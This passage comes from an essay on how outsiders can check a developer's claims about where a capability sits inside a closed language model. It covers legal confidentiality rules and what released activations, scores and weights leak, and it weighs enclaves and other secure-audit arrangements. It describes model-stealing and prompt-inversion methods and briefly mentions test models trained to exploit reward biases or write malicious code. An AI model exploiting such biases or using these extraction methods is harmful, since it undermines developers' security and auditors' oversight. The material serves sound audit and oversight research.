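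The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, meaning the products built around models, where the same company or group makes both, with exceptions for some sectors. The AI Office may inspect premises in the EU, copy records, appoint outside experts, and order a company to provide access to such a system and explain it. This could help establish whether a customer is getting a model with its virology module on or off, since that is a setting of the product. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the Act's rules on systems, and many of the rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later.

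### Redactions under California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require anyone to publish weights, architecture or training data.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

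A developer might therefore write that it had removed two paragraphs on the location of a safety mechanism because they would help someone disable it. Readers would at least learn that the paragraphs existed and the developer's ground for removing them. This is better than California's privacy act, which, according to Cen and Alur, says that its risk-assessment rule doesn't require a business to divulge trade secrets.

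The weakness is that nobody has to approve a redaction before publication, and the rule doesn't require the developer to send anyone the full version. A separate provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition might deter a developer from claiming to have removed a capability that it knew was still there.

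Amendments to the bill also removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this review doesn't include the redaction rule.

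### Overclaiming, and disclosures that add up

Critics say that developers claim more secrecy than the law gives them. *Transparent AI Navigating Between Rules on Trade Secrets and Access to Information* (2023) argues that some technical details of AI systems don't qualify as trade secrets, and that the law allows exceptions even for those that do.

Gauci argues that in practice a company can often block or delay a regulator under the AI Act merely by asserting confidentiality, while the regulator has to show that its request is strictly necessary. He wants companies to justify a confidentiality claim within 30 days or let the regulator see the material in a secure environment.

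Gauci's account is only partly convincing. He names no AI developer that has obstructed a regulator in this way, and he was writing a year before the Commission's powers over models took effect. Article 78 governs how authorities treat information and doesn't explicitly let a provider refuse a request. Gauci also says the Act fails to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators, but Article 53 makes that distinction for general-purpose models.

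His best evidence is a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A credit-scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had cited trade secrets when it refused to explain an automated decision to the person affected. On Gauci's reading, the court held that secrecy could not justify a blanket refusal, and that an authority or a court, not the company, had to decide what the law protected. The case was about data protection, so it applies to claims about a language model's layers only by analogy, though a developer is still a poor judge of whether its own secrecy is justified.

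Developers can reply that small disclosures add up. The EU's legal test supports them here, because it protects a particular combination of components even when people in the industry know each component. Two harmless-looking numbers can also reveal a third. In a standard transformer without experts, a common approximation is:

number of weights ≈ 12 × layers × (width of the residual stream)²

A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 would therefore have about 64 billion weights, not counting its vocabulary tables. A competitor who knew both numbers could estimate the model's size and, from that, roughly what it costs to run. This may be a good reason for Anthropic to rescale its layer numbers, even though a competitor could learn little from the number of layers alone.

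The reply is fair for architecture, but it would justify withholding almost anything if developers didn't have to explain what the details would reveal when combined. A developer can reasonably withhold the number of layers because it would help reveal the model's size, but would struggle to explain what a competitor could learn by combining a random seed with a program that scores multiple-choice questions.

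### What a regulator may see and what the public can check

The table shows how far the two laws reach for the main materials.

| Material | What a regulator may see | What the law makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | EU: documentation, and more if needed to assess compliance | EU: a summary of the content |
| Architecture and training methods | EU: documentation on request | nothing |
| Access to the model or its source code | EU: on request, for an evaluation under Article 92 | nothing |
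| Assessments of catastrophic risk from a new model | EU: on request, if needed to assess compliance | California: summaries, with redactions |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | California: summaries | nothing |
| Location of a part, prompts and failed attempts | EU: on request, if needed to assess compliance | nothing |
| Filtered baseline | EU: possibly, if the developer has trained one | nothing |

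Changing the confidentiality rules would not remove the limit in the last row. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission request information and access, but they don't mention requiring a developer to train a second model for comparison.

A regulator with these powers could test a localisation claim far better than the public can. If it said the claim was true, the public would have a second opinion from a body with less reason to exaggerate, but still couldn't repeat the test. The regulator might also announce nothing. California's annual reports on safety incidents, for instance, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

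Independent repetition matters because competent people make mistakes in this work, as the four wrong versions of the OLMo lens showed. If a regulator made a similar mistake while testing a closed model in private, outsiders would have nothing to compare its result with.

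## What each released item gives away

Outsiders could make that comparison if the developer published some of the test materials. The developer worries that every item reveals more than the test requires, and how much more depends on which secret the developer is protecting. A few words from a readout tool reveal almost nothing about a model's size but can reveal what the developer trained it to do. A file of recorded activations immediately reveals the width of the residual stream, and it may also expose private text that someone typed into the model.

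### The arithmetic of the Jacobian lens

The table uses the model from the earlier example, which has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It shows how much a developer would release with each item and what a reader could work out about the model's shape.

| Item (invented model) | Size | What it reveals about shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ranked words at one layer and position | 10 words | nothing |
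| Full readout at one layer and position | 100,000 scores | the width, but only to someone with more than 8,192 readouts |
| One activation vector | 8,192 numbers | the width |
| One activation vector from every layer | 655,360 numbers | the width and the depth |
| Lens matrix for one layer | 67 million numbers | the width |
| Lens matrices for every layer | 5.4 billion numbers | the width and the depth |
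| All the weights | about 64 billion numbers | everything |

An activation vector reveals the width of the residual stream, because it has one entry for each number in the stream. A lens matrix also reveals the width, because it turns one such vector into another. If the width is 8,192, the matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. The number of matrices reveals the model's depth to within one layer, because some versions of the lens leave out the last layer.

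A full set of lens matrices contains layers × width² numbers, which is about a twelfth of the number of weights in any model that fits the approximation in the previous section. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the model the matrices reveal, because each matrix averages the combined effect of all the later layers over many prompts, and many different sets of weights could produce the same averages. But neighbouring matrices differ by the effect of a single layer, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what that layer does. If layers were simple matrix multiplications, the comparison would reveal each one exactly. It is unclear how close it would come in a real transformer.

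The matrices would also be of little use to an outsider without the unembedding matrix, which is part of the weights, and some activations to read. For the dispute over three blocks of layers, a much smaller release would be enough: a grid of the similarities between every pair of layers. For this model, the grid would contain 3,160 similarities and reveal the model's depth but not its width.

### Ranked words

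Anthropic's interactive readouts from Claude show ranked words, which are about the safest thing to release. A ranked list of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 166 bits of information. An activation vector of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 131,072 bits, nearly 800 times as many. The list also doesn't reveal the width of the vector behind it, and lists reveal how many layers the model has only if the developer publishes one for every layer.

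Ranked word lists reveal more about training, because the lens that produces them is designed to make the model's internal states readable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the model trained to exploit biases in the scoring of its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one inclined to write malicious code. A developer that wanted to keep part of a model's training confidential would have to read the model's word lists carefully before publishing them.

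### Full scores and the width of a production model

Full lists of scores reveal more than ranked lists because of how the model computes them. The example model gets its 100,000 scores by multiplying the unembedding matrix by a vector with only 8,192 entries, so every list is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 basic lists. In a model of width 2, the third list a person collected would always be a weighted sum of the first two, however large the vocabulary. In the example model, lists stop adding anything new after the 8,192nd, and a standard calculation on the collected lists finds that number, which is the model's width.

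Converting the scores to probabilities hides very little. A reader can take logarithms to recover the scores apart from one added constant, then remove that constant by subtracting one token's score from all the others. Full lens readouts have the same weakness because they pass through the same unembedding matrix.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* on models OpenAI was then selling, with the company's permission. The interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the full lists.

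| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions | not published | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In tests on six open models, the method's estimate was within one of the true width for five. It gave 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

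These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 had the same weakness, changed their interfaces to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the unembedding matrix, and no obvious way to extend the method to the layers below it.

Khilar (2026) uses a toy model in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* to give a reason for that limit. In one weight matrix of the layer below, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could change without altering any output. Adding neurons that cancelled each other out didn't alter the outputs either. Querying cannot distinguish between models that always give the same outputs. Khilar doesn't prove that the result holds for realistic transformers, but if it does, full scores threaten the secrecy of the width and the last matrix but reveal little about where a virology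 module is located.

Withholding the scores has a price for outsiders, since it is what kept Claude and GPT-5 out of Chlenski and colleagues' study of surrogates.

### Activations and the text behind them

Recorded activations contain the text that produced them, even though they look like meaningless numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activations in a standard transformer. The exceptions are models deliberately built to allow such matches. They also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matching activations.

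They then wrote a program that works back from the activations to the prompt, one token at a time. Given the activations at every position of one layer in GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It also made no errors on 50 ten-token prompts in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that the task has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

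To recover a prompt from activations, the program has to run the model on candidate tokens and compare the results, so a stranger who has only a file of activations from a closed model can't use it. Someone with the weights could recover the prompt, and in principle so could an evaluator who may send prompts to the model and see the resulting activations. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this would take at most two million runs, which is a lot but not prohibitive. If the weights leak years later, anyone who kept the file will be able to recover the prompt from it.

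Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data-protection duties. Other people's rights are therefore a problem for recorded activations as well as for training data. A developer can't treat activations from customers' conversations as anonymous statistics, and activations from its hazardous virology prompts are nearly as sensitive as the prompts. The simplest answer is to record activations only on text the developer is willing to publish. Anthropic released the prompts from its workspace experiments, so activations for those prompts would reveal Claude's width but no private text.

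### Activations from two versions of a model

Activations also contain traces of training, which are much easier to see by comparing two versions of the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on the first few tokens of ordinary web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Although the text had nothing to do with cakes, translating the difference into tokens produced words such as "Culinary".

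To measure how much this gave away, researchers asked an AI agent to work out the topic of each model's training. One version of the agent saw the results of the subtraction and could send the models five prompts. Another could send fifty but saw only the models' answers.

| | With activation differences | With chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the broad subject | 91% | 39% |
| Identified it in detail | 30% | 1% |

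With the differences but no conversation, the agent still identified the broad subject for 82% of the models. This worked for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The result applies to narrow training. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also weakened the traces, and when the researchers used equal amounts of the two, the agents generally failed. The mixing sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well. A developer's production model has been through broad and varied training, so its activations alone would probably reveal much less about that training than these percentages suggest.

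A removable module is a different case because it is trained on a single field by design. Activations with the module on and off form the kind of pair that Minder and colleagues subtracted. The difference would presumably point to virology, which the developer has already announced, but it might also reveal something unannounced, such as which branch of virology supplied most of the texts. Both an outsider testing whether the module does what the developer claims and someone trying to rebuild it would want that information.

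### A few weights, and what goes in and comes out

In the example model, eight attention heads of a common size (128 numbers wide) would contain about 34 million weights, or 0.05% of the total. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of weights with auditors is unlikely to be a significant security risk. They add that products of weights and activations may be more dangerous, because someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from them.

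Records of a layer's inputs and outputs can reveal its weights. If an activation of 3 is multiplied by a weight to give 6, the weight is 2. A layer adds up many such products, so one record isn't enough to determine the weights, but each new position in the text supplies another set of equations. For a matrix that takes in 8,192 numbers, the inputs and outputs at 8,192 sufficiently varied positions, perhaps a dozen pages of text, determine every weight. An auditor has innocent reasons to ask for such records, because recording a head's inputs and outputs is a natural way to study it.

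A request for some of a model's weights can be safer than a request that seems less sensitive. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests from auditors and have someone adjudicate.

A small subset of weights can be informative to someone who reads it directly, even though an ablation would need the rest of the model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, about 7 million weights from each. He had trained one model on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. He removed the parts that connect the layers to characters, so nobody could run the models on text, and asked Claude to find the heads that copy repeated passages.

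Kundu checked Claude's answers by running the complete models, and found that they included the right head in all 15 runs. Claude often named other heads too, and in the Python model it never found the strongest of the heads that attend to the previous character. When Kundu asked what language the models had learned from, Claude answered "English" every time. In the experiment he was repeating, by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra identified the language correctly in all six attempts. The two studies used different networks and different AI readers, so it is hard to say what caused the disagreement.

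In another test, by contrast, Claude correctly identified which of two versions of a small Gemma model had learned to flatter users. It succeeded in all six runs using only the weights and the vocabulary, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts.

This is decent evidence that middle layers can reveal a familiar mechanism, but poor evidence about whether they reveal the training data. Claude looked for copying heads using a pattern that researchers have described in detail, and no such pattern is known for virology heads. A developer that published its middle layers might therefore be able to keep the virology location secret for a while, at least from people who could read the weights but not run them.

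Kundu also shows how a guess from a model's dimensions can be wrong. He padded four small game-playing networks so that each had eight inputs and four outputs, without noticing that these are the dimensions of LunarLander, a well-known test environment. Claude named LunarLander in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because of the dimensions, and was wrong in 19 of those 26.

### Full weights, checkpoints and the training data behind them

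Full weights reveal nearly everything about a model's architecture, because running them requires knowing how the layers fit together. Anyone who has the weights can also produce activations, scores and lens matrices for any prompt. The weights reveal less about the training data.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's weights reveal about its training data. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, then used the weights from before and after fine-tuning to search public text for documents that would have moved the weights in the same direction. They trained a fresh model on the 1,000 best matches and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on the real data.

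| Task | Random public text | Selected public text | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news stories by topic | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected text was a useful substitute for the real examples because a model could learn similar things from it, but it didn't closely resemble them. On a measure of distance between two collections of text, the selected documents scored 1.07 for the news task, compared with 1.11 for random documents. The real examples would have scored about 0.69. Most of the selected texts were Wikipedia passages that looked little more like the original news stories than random text did.

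On ordinary text prediction, the advantage over simpler methods depended on the model. For Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) was 2.30 with the selected documents and 2.76 with those the model predicted most easily. For the 1B version, the figures were nearly the same, at 2.61 and 2.63.

The risk to a developer is greater if its fine-tuning data is already public. When Morris and colleagues mixed the true examples into the public collection, the selected data came closer to the original as the share of true examples grew. Keeping the name of a public fine-tuning dataset secret therefore protects a developer only if nobody thinks to search that dataset. Using private documents gives more protection. All of these tests used small fine-tuning datasets, so they don't show that anyone could recover the contents of a pretraining collection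 with trillions of tokens.

Both this method and the subtraction of activations need a model from before the training as well as one from after it. A released checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, can serve as the earlier model. It has the same architecture as the later one, but the difference between their weights records what the training in between did. Morris and colleagues had only the starting and final weights, so they approximated the checkpoints in between by drawing a straight line from one to the other. Real checkpoints might have given better results, since methods for condensing training data in image recognition work better when they can follow several stages of training. A series of checkpoints would also show when each capability appeared, which would reveal something of the developer's schedule.

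Outsiders have good reasons to want checkpoints, as the relearning comparison by Shilov and colleagues showed. A developer could publish checkpoints of small test models and keep its product's checkpoints private.

### Samples of the training data

A sample of the data reveals its own contents, including any private or copyrighted text, but nothing about the architecture. It may also help someone guess the rest of the data. In the news-sorting experiment, searching a public collection of film reviews gave 36% accuracy, while searching news stories of the same kind as the original gave 82%. A competitor could tell from a few dozen sample texts which sort of collection to search. If the sample includes labels, a competitor could also train a classifier to imitate the developer's labelling rule.

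Some checks need only a small random sample. For example, an outsider can estimate what share of the texts a developer labelled as virology are really about virology by checking a random sample of 1,000. The estimate is accurate to about three percentage points, however many texts the developer labelled.

A sample of the same size is unlikely to catch the opposite mistake, where a virology text is labelled harmless. If one in 10,000 of the texts labelled harmless is about virology, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. At that rate, the developer would have missed 10,000 virology texts in a collection of 100 million, quite possibly enough to teach the rest of the model some virology. Finding them requires searching the whole collection.

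### How harmless releases add up

The width attack shows that a set of answers can leak information that no single answer contains, because the pattern appears only when the number of score lists exceeds the model's width. A developer that checked each answer separately before releasing it would have no reason to withhold any of them.

A model's short outputs reveal more to someone who can control the model. Carlini and colleagues found that they could recover tokens' scores from an interface that returned only the top-scoring token, without probabilities, if they could adjust the scores and query again. This took about four queries per token. Readers of a published page of ten ranked words don't have that control. An evaluator who can alter activations and see the top word each time comes closer to having it, so the same ten words may be safe on a web page but less safe through an interactive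 tool.

Leaks also combine across items and people. One evaluator might learn a model's width from an activation vector, another might learn its depth from a chart, and anyone who reads both reports can estimate the model's size. A developer therefore has to keep a record of everything it has released about a model, including what it shared in confidence.

### What blurring costs

The usual remedies are to release fewer numbers or less precise ones. These all weaken some checks, and some still reveal the secret.

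Rounding activations doesn't hide the model's width, because readers can still count the entries in each vector. It may not hide the prompt either. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the prompt can still be recovered if the error in each activation vector is less than half the distance to the vector for the nearest rival token. Rounding coarse enough to confuse two tokens might leave a probe for a broad topic working, but if someone patched the rounded activations into the model and the test failed, they couldn't tell whether the claim was false or the rounding had caused the failure. Rounding results mostly hides small effects. If the developer in the invented virology example had rounded benchmark scores to the nearest five points, readers would still have seen that the eight heads mattered. But they couldn't have seen whether removing the heads lowered scores on general tasks by one point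 or four, which they would need to know for the specificity test.

Rounding does the least harm to a reference lens used to check code. An outsider who confuses the vector entering a layer with the one leaving it will probably notice the mismatch even if the published numbers are rounded to two significant figures.

Adding random noise to the scores protects the weights better than it protects the width. Khilar added increasing amounts of noise to the scores of a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered unembedding matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the calculation still gave a width of 64 when the noise was as large as the scores, which would have made them useless for most purposes.

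If the developer adds fresh noise to every answer, averaging 100 repetitions of a question reduces the noise to a tenth. An honest evaluator can use this to measure a small ablation effect, and a competitor can use it to remove the protection. The developer can stop both by adding the same noise to every repetition of a question, but then the evaluator's result contains an error that the evaluator can't detect by repeating the question.

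Carlini and colleagues also describe a way to make a model look wider than it is, by adding false dimensions to the last layer and filling them with noise. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. A developer that uses this method on material for a check has to tell the outsiders, who would otherwise take the false dimensions for real ones.

Showing only some layers hides how many the model has, and it does little harm if the claim is vague. Anthropic plotted 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, which is close enough to support "from about 38%". In an 80-layer model, each gap would cover about three layers, so a break of only a layer or two in the middle band could fall between two plotted points and be missed. This approach doesn't work for a claim about a particular head, because the outsider has to know which layer the head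 is in.

A query limit low enough to stop the width calculation would also stop many tests. Chlenski and colleagues used 3,270 questions. Asking each one in full and then twice more, each time with a different sentence deleted, takes 9,810 queries, which is more than the 8,192 needed to reach the limit in the example. Carlini and colleagues add that the query limit must not depend on the true width, because it would then reveal the width. People can also get around a limit by pooling their answers or opening several accounts. To prevent that, the developer would have to track queries across all its users, which would reduce their privacy.

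Releasing scores for fewer tokens often works better than making all the scores less precise. The yes-or-no test needs the scores of only two tokens, and two scores per answer can't reveal a width greater than two, however many questions an evaluator asks. The developer therefore doesn't have to round the scores, add noise or limit the queries. But it must fix the two tokens in advance, because an evaluator who could choose new ones each time would eventually cover the vocabulary.

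Compression may similarly let outsiders compare activations without learning the model's width. A random projection, which mixes a long vector into a shorter one, roughly preserves how similar vectors are to one another while hiding how many numbers they originally contained. Morris and colleagues used projections to save storage, and found that their method still beat random selection with only 512 numbers per document. A developer could release token directions shortened in the same way, so that outsiders could redraw the grid of layers approximately. However, nobody could patch a shortened vector back into the model, and outsiders would still need the model itself to ablate a part or retrain what is left, even if the published numbers were exact.

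## Running the test while the model stays with its developer

An outsider can ablate part of a model without having a copy of it if the developer runs the ablation on request or lets the outsider run it on machines that the weights can't leave. The four main ways to arrange this differ in who sees the test questions, who sees the model's internals and whom a reader of the result has to trust.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | What the developer sees | Whom or what readers must trust |
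|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | the results of each request | every request, including the prompts | the developer |
| Secure room | the internals, without being able to take them away | whatever leaves the room, and possibly the tests | the outsider, and the developer's choice of which model to load |
| Attested hardware | the agreed results | the agreed results | the chip maker, the machine's operator and the software |
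| Zero-knowledge proof | the scores and usually the architecture | the questions and the scores | the mathematics, and whoever chose the questions |

### A research interface

A research interface would accept instructions about a closed model's internals as well as ordinary prompts. To test whether virology knowledge sits in S, an outsider would send a set of questions, name S as the part to switch off, and list the numbers they want back. The developer's software would check the request against its rules, run the model with S off, and might return only the share of correct answers. A patching request would name two prompts and ask the service to copy the activations of S from one run into the other.

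Researchers already test open models remotely. NNsight, an open-source library, lets them write an intervention in a few lines of code, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service in the United States, runs that code on models too large for most university computers. NDIF can return raw activations because anyone can download those models. The developer of a closed model would have to restrict what it returns, since repeated queries can reveal more than any single answer.

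*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) argues for research interfaces to closed models. Structured access means letting people use a model through controls that stop them from copying or misusing it. The paper draws on a survey of published research and interviews with AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access. Interpretability was one of the fields that needed the most access, because it often requires both reading and changing a model's internals.

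Yet their list of core features leaves out changing activations. They recommend output scores, stable versions, fine-tuning, more information about each model, and access to families of related models. An interface with only these features would let users run the retraining half of the removal test but not ablate S. If one model in the family were a filtered baseline, the interface would also provide the comparison that outsiders find hardest to get.

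An interface can also hide where S is. Outsiders could ask the developer to switch off "part A", or a random part of the same size, without learning which heads either part contains. This would be enough for the necessity and specificity tests, which need only scores.

With this arrangement, the outsider has only the developer's word for what was run. The service could skip the requested change and return an invented score or, more plausibly, switch off the wrong layer because of an indexing error. Outsiders can catch many errors by including requests with known answers. For example, replacing an activation with itself should change nothing, and switching off every attention head should wreck the output. These checks take little effort, but they won't catch a developer that answers them honestly and lies about S. The developer also sees all the prompts and could train its next model on them.

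### A secure room at the developer's site

A developer can instead have the outsider work on its premises, at a machine with no outside connection, and leave with only the notes and results that the developer has checked. In United States patent litigation, one side's experts similarly read the other side's source code on a computer without internet access. Casper and colleagues list secure research environments as a physical safeguard for audits that go beyond black-box access.

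In the room, the outsider can explore freely. If switching off S gives an odd result, they can look at the next layer without writing a request and waiting for approval. Most interpretability research proceeds this way, and it's the best way to find a mechanism in a place the developer didn't mention.

A secure room protects the weights better than it protects facts about them. An outsider can't memorise 64 billion numbers but can easily remember that the residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide or that S consists of eight particular heads. To protect those facts, the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. The largest models also need many processors, so the "machine in the room" would probably be a terminal connected to the developer's own computing cluster. The outsider would then have to trust the developer about what the cluster runs, much as with a research interface, though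 inspecting the weights and running their own code would make deception a lot harder.

Even if the test convinces the outsider, everyone else sees only a report. Readers have to trust that the outsider is competent and independent, and assume that the tested model is the one used in the product. The developer reviews outgoing notes to protect secrets, but could also use that review to remove unwelcome findings unless the outsider has publication rights.

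Organisations are still working out what secure access should look like. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops that the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, held in late 2025 with 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers and governments.

### How attested hardware works

An outsider may also want to keep the test questions private, because a developer that sees them could train on them and make later scores less meaningful. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Attested hardware can keep both sides' information private.

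The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make signatures that nobody can forge. The chip also encrypts everything a protected program keeps in memory, using a new key that it destroys when the program stops. Engineers call this protected memory an enclave, and even the machine's owner can't read it. Before the program receives any secrets, the chip computes a hash of the loaded software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the hash and sends it to both parties.

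A hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) solve this by building almost all of the software from public source code, in a way that always produces an identical file. Anyone can rebuild the software and check that its hash matches. The outsider also supplies a random number that the chip must include in its signed statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

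*Double Blind Evals* reports a trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August. One evaluator was AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, which used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with prompts of its own. The method has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a mock version of the model's interface, so that the evaluator can write test code without touching the real model.
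2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud provider's machine. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks for the signed statement and checks it.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs code only if both have approved it.
5. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

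OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. NIST, the US standards agency, is also collaborating with OpenMined to use PySyft for evaluations.

### What attested hardware can't guarantee

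The operator of the machine and the maker of the chip could still defeat these protections by working together. In the Gemini trial, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google, whose cloud division ran the computers. The encryption is meant for this situation, but the trial would have been more convincing on another company's cloud.

The lowest layers of software on the chip are also closed, so everyone has to trust the chip maker. *Double Blind Evals* notes that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes them hard to use against a particular evaluator. Enclaves have also had several kinds of security flaws, including leaks through side channels such as timing (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, *Attestable Audits*, 2025). Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* cautions that an enclave protects the weights only while the model is running, so a thief could still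 take them from a poorly secured backup.

The Gemini trial tested the model's outputs without switching off any of its parts. Extending the method to localisation claims would raise a problem with hidden code. A developer's code for running its model can be a trade secret, so the method lets each party hide some of its code, as long as the hidden lines call only approved functions. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, which protects the prompts well.

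In a localisation test, though, the hidden code might include the step that switches off S. The approved list would have to include ordinary arithmetic, and a program that uses only arithmetic can still zero the wrong heads. It could also scramble the answers whenever S is supposed to be removed, which would make S look vital. The outsider would need to read that step or have other proof of what it does.

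Approval also takes time. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for confidential material. Writing, approving and running one test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the test and returning the results. At this rate, twenty follow-up tests would take more than nine hours, which would seriously hinder research where each question depends on the last answer. The parties could avoid most of the delay by approving a set of tools once instead of each test separately.

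*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar setup that combines an enclave, a standard interface for reading a model's internals, and a checkpoint that limits what leaves the enclave. An evaluator would have much of the freedom of a research interface and would rely on a chip rather than the developer to verify what ran.

### What attested hardware costs

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried running interpretability tools inside an enclave. One of its staff had earlier argued for secure tests of this depth in Tlaie and Farrell (2025), *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. The test used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the timings in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave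 and has an interest in the result.

| Setup | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed, in a CPU enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | the same model on ordinary CPUs | 2.2 times the cost per token |
| The same | the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU | about 48 times the cost per token |
| GLM-5.1 in a GPU enclave, running normally (McCann-Sayles and Verma) | the same setup with protection off | 6.7% more time |
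| The same, with tools that record activations | the same setup with protection off | 33.4% more time |

The figure of 48 is the ratio of the two prices that Schnabl and colleagues give, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. Their introduction gives 21.7, which is the ratio between ordinary CPUs and the GPU, without the enclave. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and GPU enclaves have since made large models practical. *Double Blind Evals* puts the overhead of a GPU enclave below 5%, a figure taken from earlier work rather than from the Gemini trial.

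The 33.4% in the last row understates how much slower a model runs when an outsider looks inside it. Software normally speeds up a GPU by recording a sequence of instructions once and replaying it for every token. The tools that copy out activations don't work during a replay, so the model has to run in a slower mode, whether or not the enclave is on. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that another model took 0.445 seconds in normal use and 2.168 seconds with both the enclave and the tools, nearly five times as long. Most of the increase comes from the slower mode, and they think a better design could use that mode only for the layers under study. Even a fivefold slowdown is acceptable for a test of a few thousand questions.

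### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

With cryptography, nobody has to trust a chip maker, but it takes far more computation. The developer first commits to the weights by joining them to a long random number, hashing the result and publishing the hash, which might be 64 characters long. The developer can't later find different weights that produce the same hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

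The random number matters most when the secret has few possible values. If S is an unbroken run of layers in an 80-layer model, there are only 3,240 possibilities. Without the random number, anyone could hash them all and see which one matched.

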